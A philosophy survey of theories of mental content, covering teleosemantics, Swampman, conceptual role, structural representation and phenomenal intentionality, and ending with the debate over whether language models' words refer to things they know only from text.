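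### Learning and indication

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) combines function with the kind of information he had defined earlier. Suppose a jay lives in a wood where the only butterflies with a certain orange and black pattern are toxic monarchs. A certain brain state occurs whenever a monarch is in view, but at first it has no particular effect on the jay's behavior. After the jay eats a monarch and gets sick, that state makes it turn away. On Dretske's account, learning has recruited the state to control a movement *because* the state indicated monarchs. This gives the state the function of indicating monarchs, so it represents monarchs. If a harmless butterfly with the same pattern later causes the state, the jay misrepresents it as a monarch.

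But the state also indicated the orange and black pattern, and we could equally say that learning recruited it for that. On that reading, the jay correctly detects the pattern on the harmless butterfly. Dretske had already noticed this problem with some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, which guide them towards magnetic north and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's own magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

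In 1986 Dretske proposed that determinate content requires an ability to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because there would then be no fixed list of patterns, sounds and smells for the state to represent instead of the butterfly. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. The requirement also seems to rule out innate representations, and by 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped it as a general condition, though he still thought that content could explain an animal's behaviour only if learning was involved. Fodor complained that only a teacher's intentions settle what a learner was learning about. His complaint applies to the jay as well, and the jay has no teacher. The best we can do is to look at which feature of the butterflies made the lesson worth learning, and that feature is their toxicity, which the jay can't see.

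### The frog

A frog snaps at passing flies and also at small dark pellets. In both cases, a state of its visual system makes its tongue shoot out. This state is largely innate, so its function has to come from natural selection.

For Millikan, what a state means depends on how it is used. On her view, every representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, it is the producer of the signal, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The slap means that there is danger at that place and time, because that is what past slaps had to match for diving to help beavers survive. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. Snapping helped ancestral frogs when there was food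 in front of them, so the state means that there is frog food there, and it is in error when a pellet causes it.

Papineau also looks to the consumer, but he concludes that the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction, rather than food. He reasons from the specific job of the prey-catching system, the one that other parts of the frog don't do, which is to catch flying insects. If the frog catches an insect but fails to swallow or digest it, the fault may lie outside that system.

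Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to. Frogs' eyes and brains respond to things that are small, dark and moving, not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the frog's perceptual state means that something small, dark and moving is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Mistakes are still possible. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

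Neander also has to explain why the state isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the thing that reflected it, and not the other way round. This resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, except that the asymmetry lies in why a mechanism survived, not in what would happen now.

The differences between the contents are easier to see if we try each one on several targets.

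| | What the state means | Healthy frog, small dark pellet | Damaged frog, human hand | Damaged frog, large pale moth it can eat | Healthy frog, small dark poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is there | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Papineau | A flying insect is there | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is there | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

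All three philosophers could agree about every event in the evolution of frogs and still fill in the table differently, because they disagree about which part of that history matters. Paul Pietroski uses the story of the kimu to object to Millikan's view. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They like being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and this keeps them away from the snorf. For Neander, the state represents red, but Millikan has to say that it represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognise one.

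Papineau replies that the story is convincing only if we imagine the kimu with a general visual system, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. His theory would then allow the state to mean red, because the state would have to match red for all those activities to succeed. If the state only gets the kimu away from snorf, he sees nothing odd in reading it as "no snorf here".

I don't see a way to settle this from the history alone. The content Neander assigns suits a scientist who wants to know how a frog picks out its target, since mainstream vision scientists assume that an animal registers an object's surface features before anything else about it. Someone who wants to know why snapping has benefited frogs is better served by Millikan's. The frog may be a poor guide to human beliefs, which serve many different purposes and so leave fewer interpretations open.

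A different objection is that selection rewards success, and false beliefs sometimes succeed. Suppose people who overestimate their own popularity are more enterprising, and evolution preserved the tendency to overestimate it for that reason. The belief would then serve its function by being false. Papineau answers that one belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. The belief that I am popular may boost my confidence, but it also guides my choices. If I enter a popularity contest because I want the prize money, I will get it only if the belief is true. This answer seems right, but it works only if we already know that guidance is the function relevant to truth.

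### Swampman

If content comes from history, a being without a history should have no thoughts. Davidson accepted this conclusion about an imaginary case of his own. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

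Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts at all. He doesn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he doesn't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. The reason is his lack of a causal history, not his accidental origin. In a footnote, Davidson wrote that Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

Davidson used a comparison with sunburn to explain how two people could be physically alike but think different things. Two patches of skin could be in exactly the same condition even if the sun burned only one of them, and only that one would be sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief can be a state of the brain even if it counts as a belief about water only because of what caused it.

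Many people nevertheless find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, especially if he has experiences. If he sees a ripe tomato and it seems to him that something red is there, that experience already looks like a state with content.

One reply is to accept the result and explain away our reluctance. Swampman's eyes look as though they are for seeing. In nature, anything so well organised has a history of selection, so we assume a function even when we are told there was no such history. Neander argued that we make the same mistake about Swampman's thoughts.

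This is fairly convincing about memory. Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, however vivid his impressions are, and any match between those impressions and real events is luck. It is less convincing about what he does next. Suppose he opens the fridge, sees milk, closes the door and comes back an hour later to get it. His brain state now depends on the milk just as Davidson's would have, so luck no longer explains the match between them. Davidson could say that the hour has given Swampman some history, and someone who thinks learning can create functions might agree. On a theory that requires evolutionary selection, Swampman would not think there is milk in the fridge even after years of fetching it.

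Papineau points out that ascribing a biological function to a representational system explains why the system exists. But he reports that opponents reply that we can use beliefs to explain what people do without explaining how believers came to exist. Swampman's walk to the fridge is a good example for the opponents, because we seem able to explain it by his beliefs even though he lacks the history.

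A second way to defend the theory is to deny that Swampman tests it. Water was H₂O even in 1700, when people could easily imagine that there could be water without H₂O. Neander and Millikan say that representation also has a hidden nature, but a historical one. Some biological kinds already depend on history in this way. If lightning assembled a creature in the exact form of a horse, it would not be anyone's offspring, and on many views it would not belong to the species.

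Millikan defends this in her 1996 paper *On Swampkinds*. For her, the members of a real kind resemble one another for a reason, so what we learn from some of them is a guide to the rest. Humans resemble one another because they share ancestors, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, she also argues that sharing a functional organisation is not enough to make things a single subject for science. If that were all humans, apes, Martians and robots had in common, each would need its own psychology.

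That is a good argument about Martians and robots, but Swampman is built like a human. Every generalisation about how human brains work would be true of him, so a neuroscientist who didn't know about the lightning could study him for years and make no false predictions. Millikan can answer that the neuroscientist would be right only by luck. But the analogy with water still requires some reason to think that the hidden nature is a matter of history. Chemists found that water's present structure explains how it behaves, and Swampman has all the present structure that Davidson had.

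Papineau has a more modest version of the reply. According to the Stanford entry, he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what representations *actually* are, so a merely possible Swampman could have thoughts without refuting it. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't reduce representation to selected function and also allow that representation could exist without selected function. Even if Papineau is right, his version helps little with replayed computations, because people can build them. We want to know whether the states of such a machine would have content, not just whether the states of animals have it through selection.

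The remaining option is to keep functions but define them with little or no reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's visual states then have the function of carrying information about what is in front of him, because this would help him survive. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, although the population used to judge what is regular may include past organisms.

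These theories can give Swampman thoughts, but they make malfunction harder to explain. Suppose lightning also gave him a cloudy lens in one eye. On a historical theory, the lens can't be faulty, because it was never for anything. Nanay can call it faulty, since a clear lens would help. But an appendix that digested wood might help too, and we don't call the human appendix faulty for not doing so. Nanay therefore needs to specify which possible improvements count, much as Fodor and Dretske had to specify which possible situations count. Piccinini's version avoids the appendix problem by looking at what such parts regularly do. It is unclear how this applies to Swampman, who is the only one of his kind unless we count him with the humans he resembles.

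### A past link without a present one

None of the historical theories requires a state to be causally connected to its object now. A heart that surgeons keep beating in a dish still has the function of pumping blood, even with no blood in it. Likewise, if we disconnected a frog's optic nerve from its eyes and fed it signals recorded earlier, when a fly went past, the usual state would occur in the frog's brain and its tongue would shoot out. On these theories, the state would keep its function and therefore its content.

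On Millikan's account, the time and place at which a signal occurs are part of the signal. If someone plays beavers a recorded tail slap on Friday, the sound means danger here on Friday, and it is false. The frog's state similarly means that there is food in front of it now. Neander would describe the target differently, but she would also count the state as a mistake. The state still *carries information* about Monday's fly in Dretske's sense, but does not represent it.

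Unlike the informational view, these theories provide an answer for the counting machine. Its designers built it to report on the room it is in, so when the re-run puts 2 in the register on Friday and the room is freezing, the register is wrong about Friday. The owners could change what counts as an error by deciding to use the machine to review Monday's readings, just as moving the soft-drink machine to Panama changed what counted as an error for it. A brain has no owners who could give it a new use, so on these theories a brain running on recorded signals would mostly have false beliefs about its present surroundings.

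The state playback is less clear, because it matters which register the playback drives. If it drives the original machine's register, an outside device is interfering with that register, much as an electrode might set off the frog's state. The register keeps its old function, so a 2 in it still means two hot readings in a row. If the playback drives a separate register built just to display the recording, that register never acquired the function of tracking the room's temperature. It may have a new function, which is to show what the original register held on Monday. The two playbacks could be physically identical and go through the same states, in which case only their pasts would distinguish them.

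If someone saves the counting program and loads it onto another computer, the new copy exists because the old one worked, and it can inherit the old one's functions. Swampman has no such history, because nothing copied him from Davidson. If lightning assembled a counting machine with a working thermometer in a swamp, its register would respond to the air around it exactly as the original's responds to the air in its room. On the historical theories, though, its 2 would mean nothing until someone found a use for it.

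## Meaning without a link to the world

Swampman and the counting machine that lightning assembled work just as the originals do, despite their different pasts. Some philosophers think a state's content comes from how the system works now. Others think it comes from what it is like to be the system, or from how well we can predict the system by treating it as a thinker. These views give causal contact with things a smaller role in determining content than the historical theories do, and some give it none.

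### Conceptual role

Someone who understands "and" will infer "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and will accept the whole sentence if she accepts each half. Understanding "and" seems to involve little more than making these inferences. The word doesn't refer to anything in the world in the way that the concept HORSE refers to horses.

Conceptual role theories explain other concepts in the same way, by what leads a person to have a thought and what the thought leads to. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, includes in a thought's role both the effects it has and those it would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. He leaves out causes and effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as the way happy thoughts may strengthen someone's immune system. Excluding these is sensible, but it is hard to say in general which ones to exclude without relying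 on what the thoughts mean.

Putnam's twins are a problem for this view. An Earth person's WATER thoughts lead her to drink, wash and water the garden, and her twin's thoughts do the same, so the two concepts seem to have the same role even though they refer to different liquids. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) wanted an account of meaning that would suit cognitive science and defended a theory with two factors. One factor is the thought's role inside the head, which gives it *narrow content*, the content that physical duplicates share. The other is the thought's relation to the world, which settles what it refers to. Narrow content needs no link to the world, and it explains why both twins go to the tap when they are thirsty.

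In a passage included in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman counts relations to things in the world, past and future, as part of a concept's role rather than as a separate factor. On his version, the twins' concepts have different roles, and so do Davidson's and Swampman's.

It is also unclear how much of the role matters. Suppose a vet infers from "that is a dog" that the animal should have 42 teeth, and a child doesn't. If every inference counts, the vet and the child have different concepts, and it is hard to see how they could disagree about dogs. The view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole theory is called *holism*. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* contrasts it with *molecularism*, on which content depends on only a small part of the theory, so that "chase" might mean "try to catch". But a molecularist needs a reason to include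 that connection and exclude the one about teeth. It is obvious which few inferences matter for "and", but not for DOG.

### Thinkers without senses

If the word "and" gets its meaning from its role in reasoning alone, a mind might have some thoughts without ever having been in contact with anything. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) calls such a mind a *pure thinker*, which can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. He uses it to argue against the claim that no one could think without being able to sense, either then or earlier.

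He counts inputs from outside, sensory experience, and picture-like representation each as sensing, so a pure thinker has none of them. Avicenna, an eleventh-century philosopher, imagined a similar case in which a man is created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs. But the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he isn't a pure thinker.

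Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise. For example, we can imagine an AI system that has no inputs but judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He considers several reasons to think this is impossible. One is that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for RED but much less so for TWO. Another is that every concept needs a relation to the thinker's surroundings. Twin Earth supports this for WATER, but nobody has a convincing Twin Earth story about PLUS.

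Millikan and Neander could answer this argument as they answer Swampman, by saying that if representation has a hidden historical nature, imagining a thinker with no history doesn't show that there could be one. Chalmers allows that thinking might have a hidden nature, but he doubts it. If a system lacked only this hidden ingredient, he says, we could say that it "schminks", and schminking would matter about as much as thinking does. This is a good reply for questions about how a system reasons, but it helps less with what the system's states are about, because defenders of historical theories can agree that the system reasons well and still deny that it reasons about anything.

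According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about logic and arithmetic, and could think that it exists. It could have the concepts of object, cause, law and truth. It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, or suppose that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it could introspect, it might develop a small science of the patterns in its own thinking.

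A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp redness, loudness or pain. Its idea of red would be like that of Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has learned all the physics of colour in a black-and-white room. It might understand space as a mathematical structure, but not as people experience it. It couldn't look at a thing and think "that", and it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water. It could think about "the person with such-and-such features", who might be Obama, but that isn't quite the same as thinking about Obama himself. Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers would be largely *structuralist*, at least about the non-mental world. They could think about how things are related, but not about what they are like apart from their relations.

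### Maps and adding machines

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer. A map is useful because its points are arranged like the towns they stand for, and some philosophers think mental states also represent things by sharing their structure.

In *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Robert Cummins gives a general reason to look for an alternative to dependence theories. He argues that psychologists use representation to explain how a system gets into states that vary with the world. This explanation would be circular if representing something were the same as varying with it.

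Cummins's own model was the adding machine. Let x and y be buttons, g(x, y) the display that results from pressing them, and I an interpretation that assigns a number to each button and display. Then the machine adds if

- I(g(x, y)) = I(x) + I(y)

for every pair of buttons it is supposed to handle. The displays represent sums because the physical process runs parallel to the arithmetic. No number has ever caused a display to light up, so a causal theory has trouble with this case, while a structural theory handles it easily. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, considers the proposal that carrying information is just having a content under such an interpretation. She wants something more, namely an account of how assigning contents helps to explain a mind.

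In a later book, Cummins held that a representation represents whatever has its structure, and he accepted that this might be many things. He attributed error to how a system uses a representation. If a tourist tries to navigate Lyon with a map of Paris, the map still represents Paris accurately, and the mistake is in how she uses it.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines the match precisely. Let V be a relation between internal states v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation between things in the world. There is a *structural correspondence* between them if some function f takes the states onto the things in such a way that, for every i and j,

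- V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

For a map, V might be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of".

### Newman's objection

This condition is far too easy to meet. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world.

Among the values 0, 1 and 2 of the counting machine's register, the relation "less than" holds for three pairs: (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). We can order any three objects in the same way, such as a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat. If we match 0 with the spoon, 1 with the Moon and 2 with the hat, the corresponding pairs are (spoon, Moon), (spoon, hat) and (Moon, hat). In set theory a relation is a set of pairs, so these three pairs form a relation, R, which orders the objects exactly as "less than" orders the numbers.

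We could have matched the numbers with the objects in six ways, each of which gives a different relation with the same structure. None of this depends on what the objects are like. If we are told only that some relation orders the objects of a collection as 0, 1 and 2 are ordered, all we learn is that there are three of them. The same method transfers any structure to any collection of the right size. As *Is Structure Not Enough* puts Newman's conclusion, the number of things is all that remains for us to discover by observation. On that view, according to *Structural Representation Again* (2013), physics would be "nothing more than counting". Russell conceded the point. (Putnam later used a similar construction to argue that a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind.)

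If a theory of content says that a register's states represent whatever they match, then the register would represent the spoon, the Moon and the hat as well as any run of hot readings.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. If the claim is only that some relation or other has a given structure, it amounts to a claim about how many objects there are. If it is about the structure of particular relations, it is far from trivial. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of an object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations between them, and only six are orderings of the kind above. If we learn that "heavier than" orders three stones in this way, we learn, for instance, that no two of them weigh the same. But this assumes that we can already think about heaviness, and a theory of content is supposed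 to explain how we can.

Arithmetic may be an exception. On one view in the philosophy of mathematics, numbers are only positions in a structure, so it doesn't matter which objects fill them. If that view is right, Newman's objection is a small problem for a pure thinker's thoughts about primes, but a much bigger one for its thoughts about physics.

### Which relations count

A common reply to Newman is to count only natural relations. Being heavier than something is a real way things can differ, while R is just a list. In 1984 David Lewis defended a similar reply to a related argument of Putnam's. He held that, among the interpretations that fit what people say, the right one assigns the more natural properties. Others require the relations to be causal, so that a model of a storm matches the storm only if events in the storm cause one another in the pattern the model shows.

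A pure thinker might use the same reply. Chalmers counts causal concepts and the concept of a law as structural, so when the thinker supposes that three quantities are related by a law, its thought isn't true of just any three things. Causation is then part of what the thinker thinks about, but the quantities need not have had any effect on the thinker, and it could be right about the laws of a world it has never sensed. But something has to give its concept of a law content. Chalmers thinks this content comes mainly from the concept's role in the thinker's reasoning, and an unnatural relation might fit that role equally well. Lewis would say that the concept refers to the natural relation simply because that relation is natural, whether or not anyone can explain why. Without some such principle, the objection applies again to the concept of a law.

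Even with the principle, too many things match. Three stones can be ordered by weight, age, temperature or distance from the door, and each ordering is natural. A register with three values will always fit a great many things. A richer structure would leave fewer candidates, since a plan of ten thousand streets is unlikely to fit two cities.

Shea thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much, and that any restriction needs a reason. He bases his own restriction on how a system uses its states. The system's processing must respond to the relation between the states, and the relation in the world must matter for the tasks the system performs. Vervet monkeys, for example, have alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so a relation between the calls matches "higher than".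 But no monkey compares the calls in this way, so the relation represents nothing. Shea also points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London have always matched the towns and rivers of India under some mapping, but the Survey of India was still an achievement because it produced a match that people could use.

Shea's main example of a match that an animal uses comes from rats. A *place cell* is a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, even while the rat is resting. Before the rat sets off for food, cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and the evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan. If it picks the route with the shortest sequence, this works only because cells that activate one another stand for places that are close together. So,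 on Shea's account, when one cell activates another, this represents that the two places are near each other.

Causation clearly plays a role again here. The rat's processing responds causally to the order in which cells fire, its past successes in finding food help to make this a task for it, and most place cells stand for a place partly because they fire there. But Shea allows a cell to represent a place without ever having responded to it. If we added a cell that was insensitive to location, its connections to the other cells could make it stand for a place, just as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a village because of where it is on the page. The network as a whole needs a link to the world, but not every state in it does. This seems a better account of maps than either extreme. However, it covers only relatively simple, non-conscious representation, and Shea sets aside beliefs and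 conscious states. Artiga (2026) doubts that any interpretation of structural representation can serve the purposes for which recent authors use the notion.

### Content from experience

Structure leaves out what red looks like, but on another view, content begins with such experience. Horgan and Tienson (2002) hold that some content depends on experience alone, and they call it *phenomenal intentionality*.

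Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked. Your experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of you and it is crooked. Now suppose that a brain in a vat has had experiences exactly like yours throughout its existence. It also has an experience of a crooked picture, and its experience would be accurate under the same conditions, although in the vat those conditions don't hold. Horgan and Tienson argue that:

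1. Much of the content in human mental life depends only on what our experiences are like.
2. What our experiences are like depends only on what is going on inside us.
3. So much of the content in human mental life depends only on what is going on inside us.

If the argument is sound, no theory that bases *all* content on causes, learning or natural selection can be right. Horgan and Tienson agree that referring to someone also requires the right relation to that person. A mind with no body or surroundings could have a thought that seems to it exactly as yours does when you think that Bill Clinton was president. Its thought would be as if about such a person, but it wouldn't refer to Clinton or anyone else, because the mind has never stood in the right relation to anyone.

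They support the second premise by arguing that outside things affect experience only through signals to the brain, so the same brain activity would produce the same experience in a vat. That doesn't quite follow, since experience might be like Davidson's sunburn, which counts as sunburn only because of its cause. Most people would reject this comparison, because they find it hard to believe that two people with identical brains could differ in whether they are in pain just because of their ancestors. But Dretske accepted a conclusion of this kind in the 1990s, when he denied that Swampman would have experiences.

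The first premise is more plausible for seeing than for abstract thought. Horgan and Tienson argue that there is something it is like to think that rabbits have tails, and that thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts would feel different. Many philosophers suspect that the difference lies in the words that run through a person's head. Horgan and Tienson answer that someone who is cooking while talking about philosophy can think, without putting it into words, that a tool is in the cabinet.

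Whatever causes a state by being a rabbit also causes it by being a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, reports a common argument that causal relations and selected functions can't distinguish the two, so only experience can make a thought definitely about rabbits. Experience might also answer Newman's objection by picking out one relation from the many that match. But it is not clear how a feeling would do this. Saying that the thought just feels as if it is about rabbits restates the fact that needs explaining.

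Supporters disagree about states that involve no experience. Kriegel describes four positions. On the strictest, such states have no content. On the second, they derive their content from experiences. On the third, which Searle holds, states have original content if they could become conscious. An example is a person's belief that 13.46 is greater than 8.27 when they aren't thinking about numbers. The most permissive position requires only a suitable relation to conscious states, such as belonging to the same web of inferences.

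### Content from interpretation

Dennett describes an *intentional stance*, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess computers, whose moves they can often predict without knowing anything about the program. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett holds that a believer just is a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way. If two interpretations predict equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right, and so nothing for experience to settle.

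Dennett considers a thermostat. We could say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to different parts. If we give it several ways of detecting heat, control over its own fuel supply, and information about the house and the people in it, each addition reduces the number of other settings in which it would work and makes it more definite what its states are about. Adding streets to a plan has the same effect, except that Dennett's thermostat is also connected to the house.

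One objection is that interpreters have beliefs too, so somebody would have to interpret them. Dennett replies that nobody needs to do any interpreting. The system's behaviour only has to contain a pattern that an interpreter could use, and the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. That answers the regress, but it doesn't answer Ned Block's objection that behaviour isn't enough. Block imagined a machine that conducts an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and he denied that it thinks.

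### The duplicate and the four runs

The table applies these views to Swampman and to repetitions of a program rich enough to have thoughts, if any program is.

| | Swampman | Live run and re-run on recorded inputs | State playback | Guarded playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role (Block) | Davidson's narrow content | The same narrow content | None of its own | Unclear |
| Matching sequence of states, with no further condition | The same as Davidson | The same content | The same content | The same content |
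| Structure in use (Shea) | None at first | The same content | None, unless something uses the states | None, unless something uses the states |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Davidson's narrow content | The same narrow content if both have the same experiences | Depends on whether it has experiences | Depends on whether it has experiences |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Beliefs, like Davidson | Beliefs | No beliefs, or very few | Beliefs |

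Swampman has no past successes, so nothing yet counts as a task for him on Shea's account. But Shea lets tasks arise from learning and from an organism's own survival, so Swampman could acquire them without evolution. On Block's view, and on Horgan and Tienson's, he can have narrow content at once, but he can't yet refer to Davidson's old friends. Chalmers mentions a similar case from Peter Unger, in which a being has never had senses but is now exactly like someone who has lost theirs. He notes that some philosophers would deny that this being can think, while others would accept that it can.

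In a state playback, a state has no effect on the next one, so it lacks most of the role that Block requires. It may keep a little of that role, since a 2 will still set off the alarm if the counting machine's register is still wired to it. The guarded playback is a harder case for Block, because his definition mentions both the effects a thought has and those it would have had. The standby copy ensures that a state would have had the required effects in other circumstances, but it doesn't have them in the actual run.

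The standby doesn't help on Shea's account, because as long as the recording drives the states, the relations between them don't explain the machine's success. But a replayed sequence could still represent something if another part of the system uses it. Suppose an experimenter recorded the firing of a rat's place cells and later used electrodes to set off the same cells in the same order. No cell would cause the next to fire, but if the rest of the rat's brain still used the length of the sequence to choose a route, the sequence could still represent that route. If the experimenter replayed the whole brain this way, no part would be left to use the replayed activity.

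For Dennett, an observer who knew Monday's inputs could predict a state playback by treating it as a thinker, until someone interfered with it. After that, only someone who knew the recording could predict it correctly. Treating the guarded playback as a thinker would still predict it after any such interference, and Dennett can say that the beliefs belong to the whole machine, including the standby copy.

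Under phenomenal intentionality, we can't tell which of the runs have states that are about anything until we know which have experiences. So we can't argue that a playback feels nothing because its states are about nothing, since its lack of content would have to follow from its lack of experience.

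## Whether language models refer to things they know only from text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to what people wrote. If the training material is all text, the model has never received a direct signal from Paris, yet it can produce pages that seem to be about Paris. Unlike Chalmers's pure thinkers, such a model has an input, and much of that input exists because people lived in Paris, visited it or read about it. Philosophers disagree about whether such an indirect link lets the model's words refer to the city.

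### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that language models don't refer to things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells their thought experiment, in which two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it works out which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. When it sends the signals for "coconut", it doesn't seem to be talking about coconuts.

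Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, since it has never perceived the things involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this out of their version, because language models were already giving plausible answers to questions of that sort. The argument doesn't need the octopus to make mistakes:

1. A model trained on text receives only linguistic form, that is, strings of signals and the patterns they make.
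2. Form doesn't determine what a word refers to.
3. So the model's words don't refer to anything.

Bender and Koller's argument was mainly about whether a system could *learn* from form alone how words connect to something beyond language, which is a separate question from whether its words *have* such a connection. Putnam pointed out that someone who has never learned to tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to beeches.

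### What a reader can borrow

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the first premise. People have used the strings a model trains on to refer to things, so the strings are not bare forms. On a historical theory of reference, that past use can matter even if the model has no access to it.

They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His statement is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his one substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. But unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back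 to Peano.

This is Kripke's Gödel case again, but with a speaker who got the name from a single line of text. Now suppose a model trains on the same line and produces the same false sentence. The argument for reference is:

1. A speaker's use of a name refers to a person if the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to that person in the right way.
2. Belonging to the community doesn't require any experience of the person, true beliefs about them or ability to recognise them.
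3. A model that picks up "Peano" from the community's writings, and uses it much as they do, belongs to the community in the relevant sense.
4. So the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave the third premise open, saying only that it has some initial plausibility and that the usual objections to it are weak. They support it with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with nothing but a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to exchange messages and wrote that Peano proved incompleteness, most people would say that he had referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that it is possible to refer to something known only from text. But Izzy is human, with wants and presumably experiences, so someone who thinks that models fail to refer because they lack something other than senses can agree that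 Izzy refers to Peano.

Steffen Koch defended a stronger view in 2025. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argues that, at least for proper names and some related terms, model-generated text can meet Kripke's conditions for successful reference by inheriting reference from the training data.

### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Kripke's chains need speakers who intend to use a name as others did, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions:

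1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had suitable intentions and beliefs about the words.
2. Language models don't have these intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to decide which kind of bat she was talking about. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," only the speaker's intention settles who was wearing whose glasses.

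These examples show that something must determine which of a word's established meanings applies, but not that a word with only one established meaning also needs an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. They argue that any string could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker must somehow select one. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the string's history determines which language it belongs to, since the "Peano" in the training data came from people writing about Peano in actual languages.

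Kripke's view of names supports Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position. He said that if he heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark, he would lack the intention required to refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that it depends on how much this intention involves. If Luke had to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, he would be referring to Gödel, but he isn't. It is more plausible that he only has to intend the name to refer to whoever his community uses it for. This can't require explicit thoughts about communities and reference, because small children use names without them. At most, it requires an implicit tendency to conform to the community's use. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have that tendency, and warn against requiring more of models than of children.

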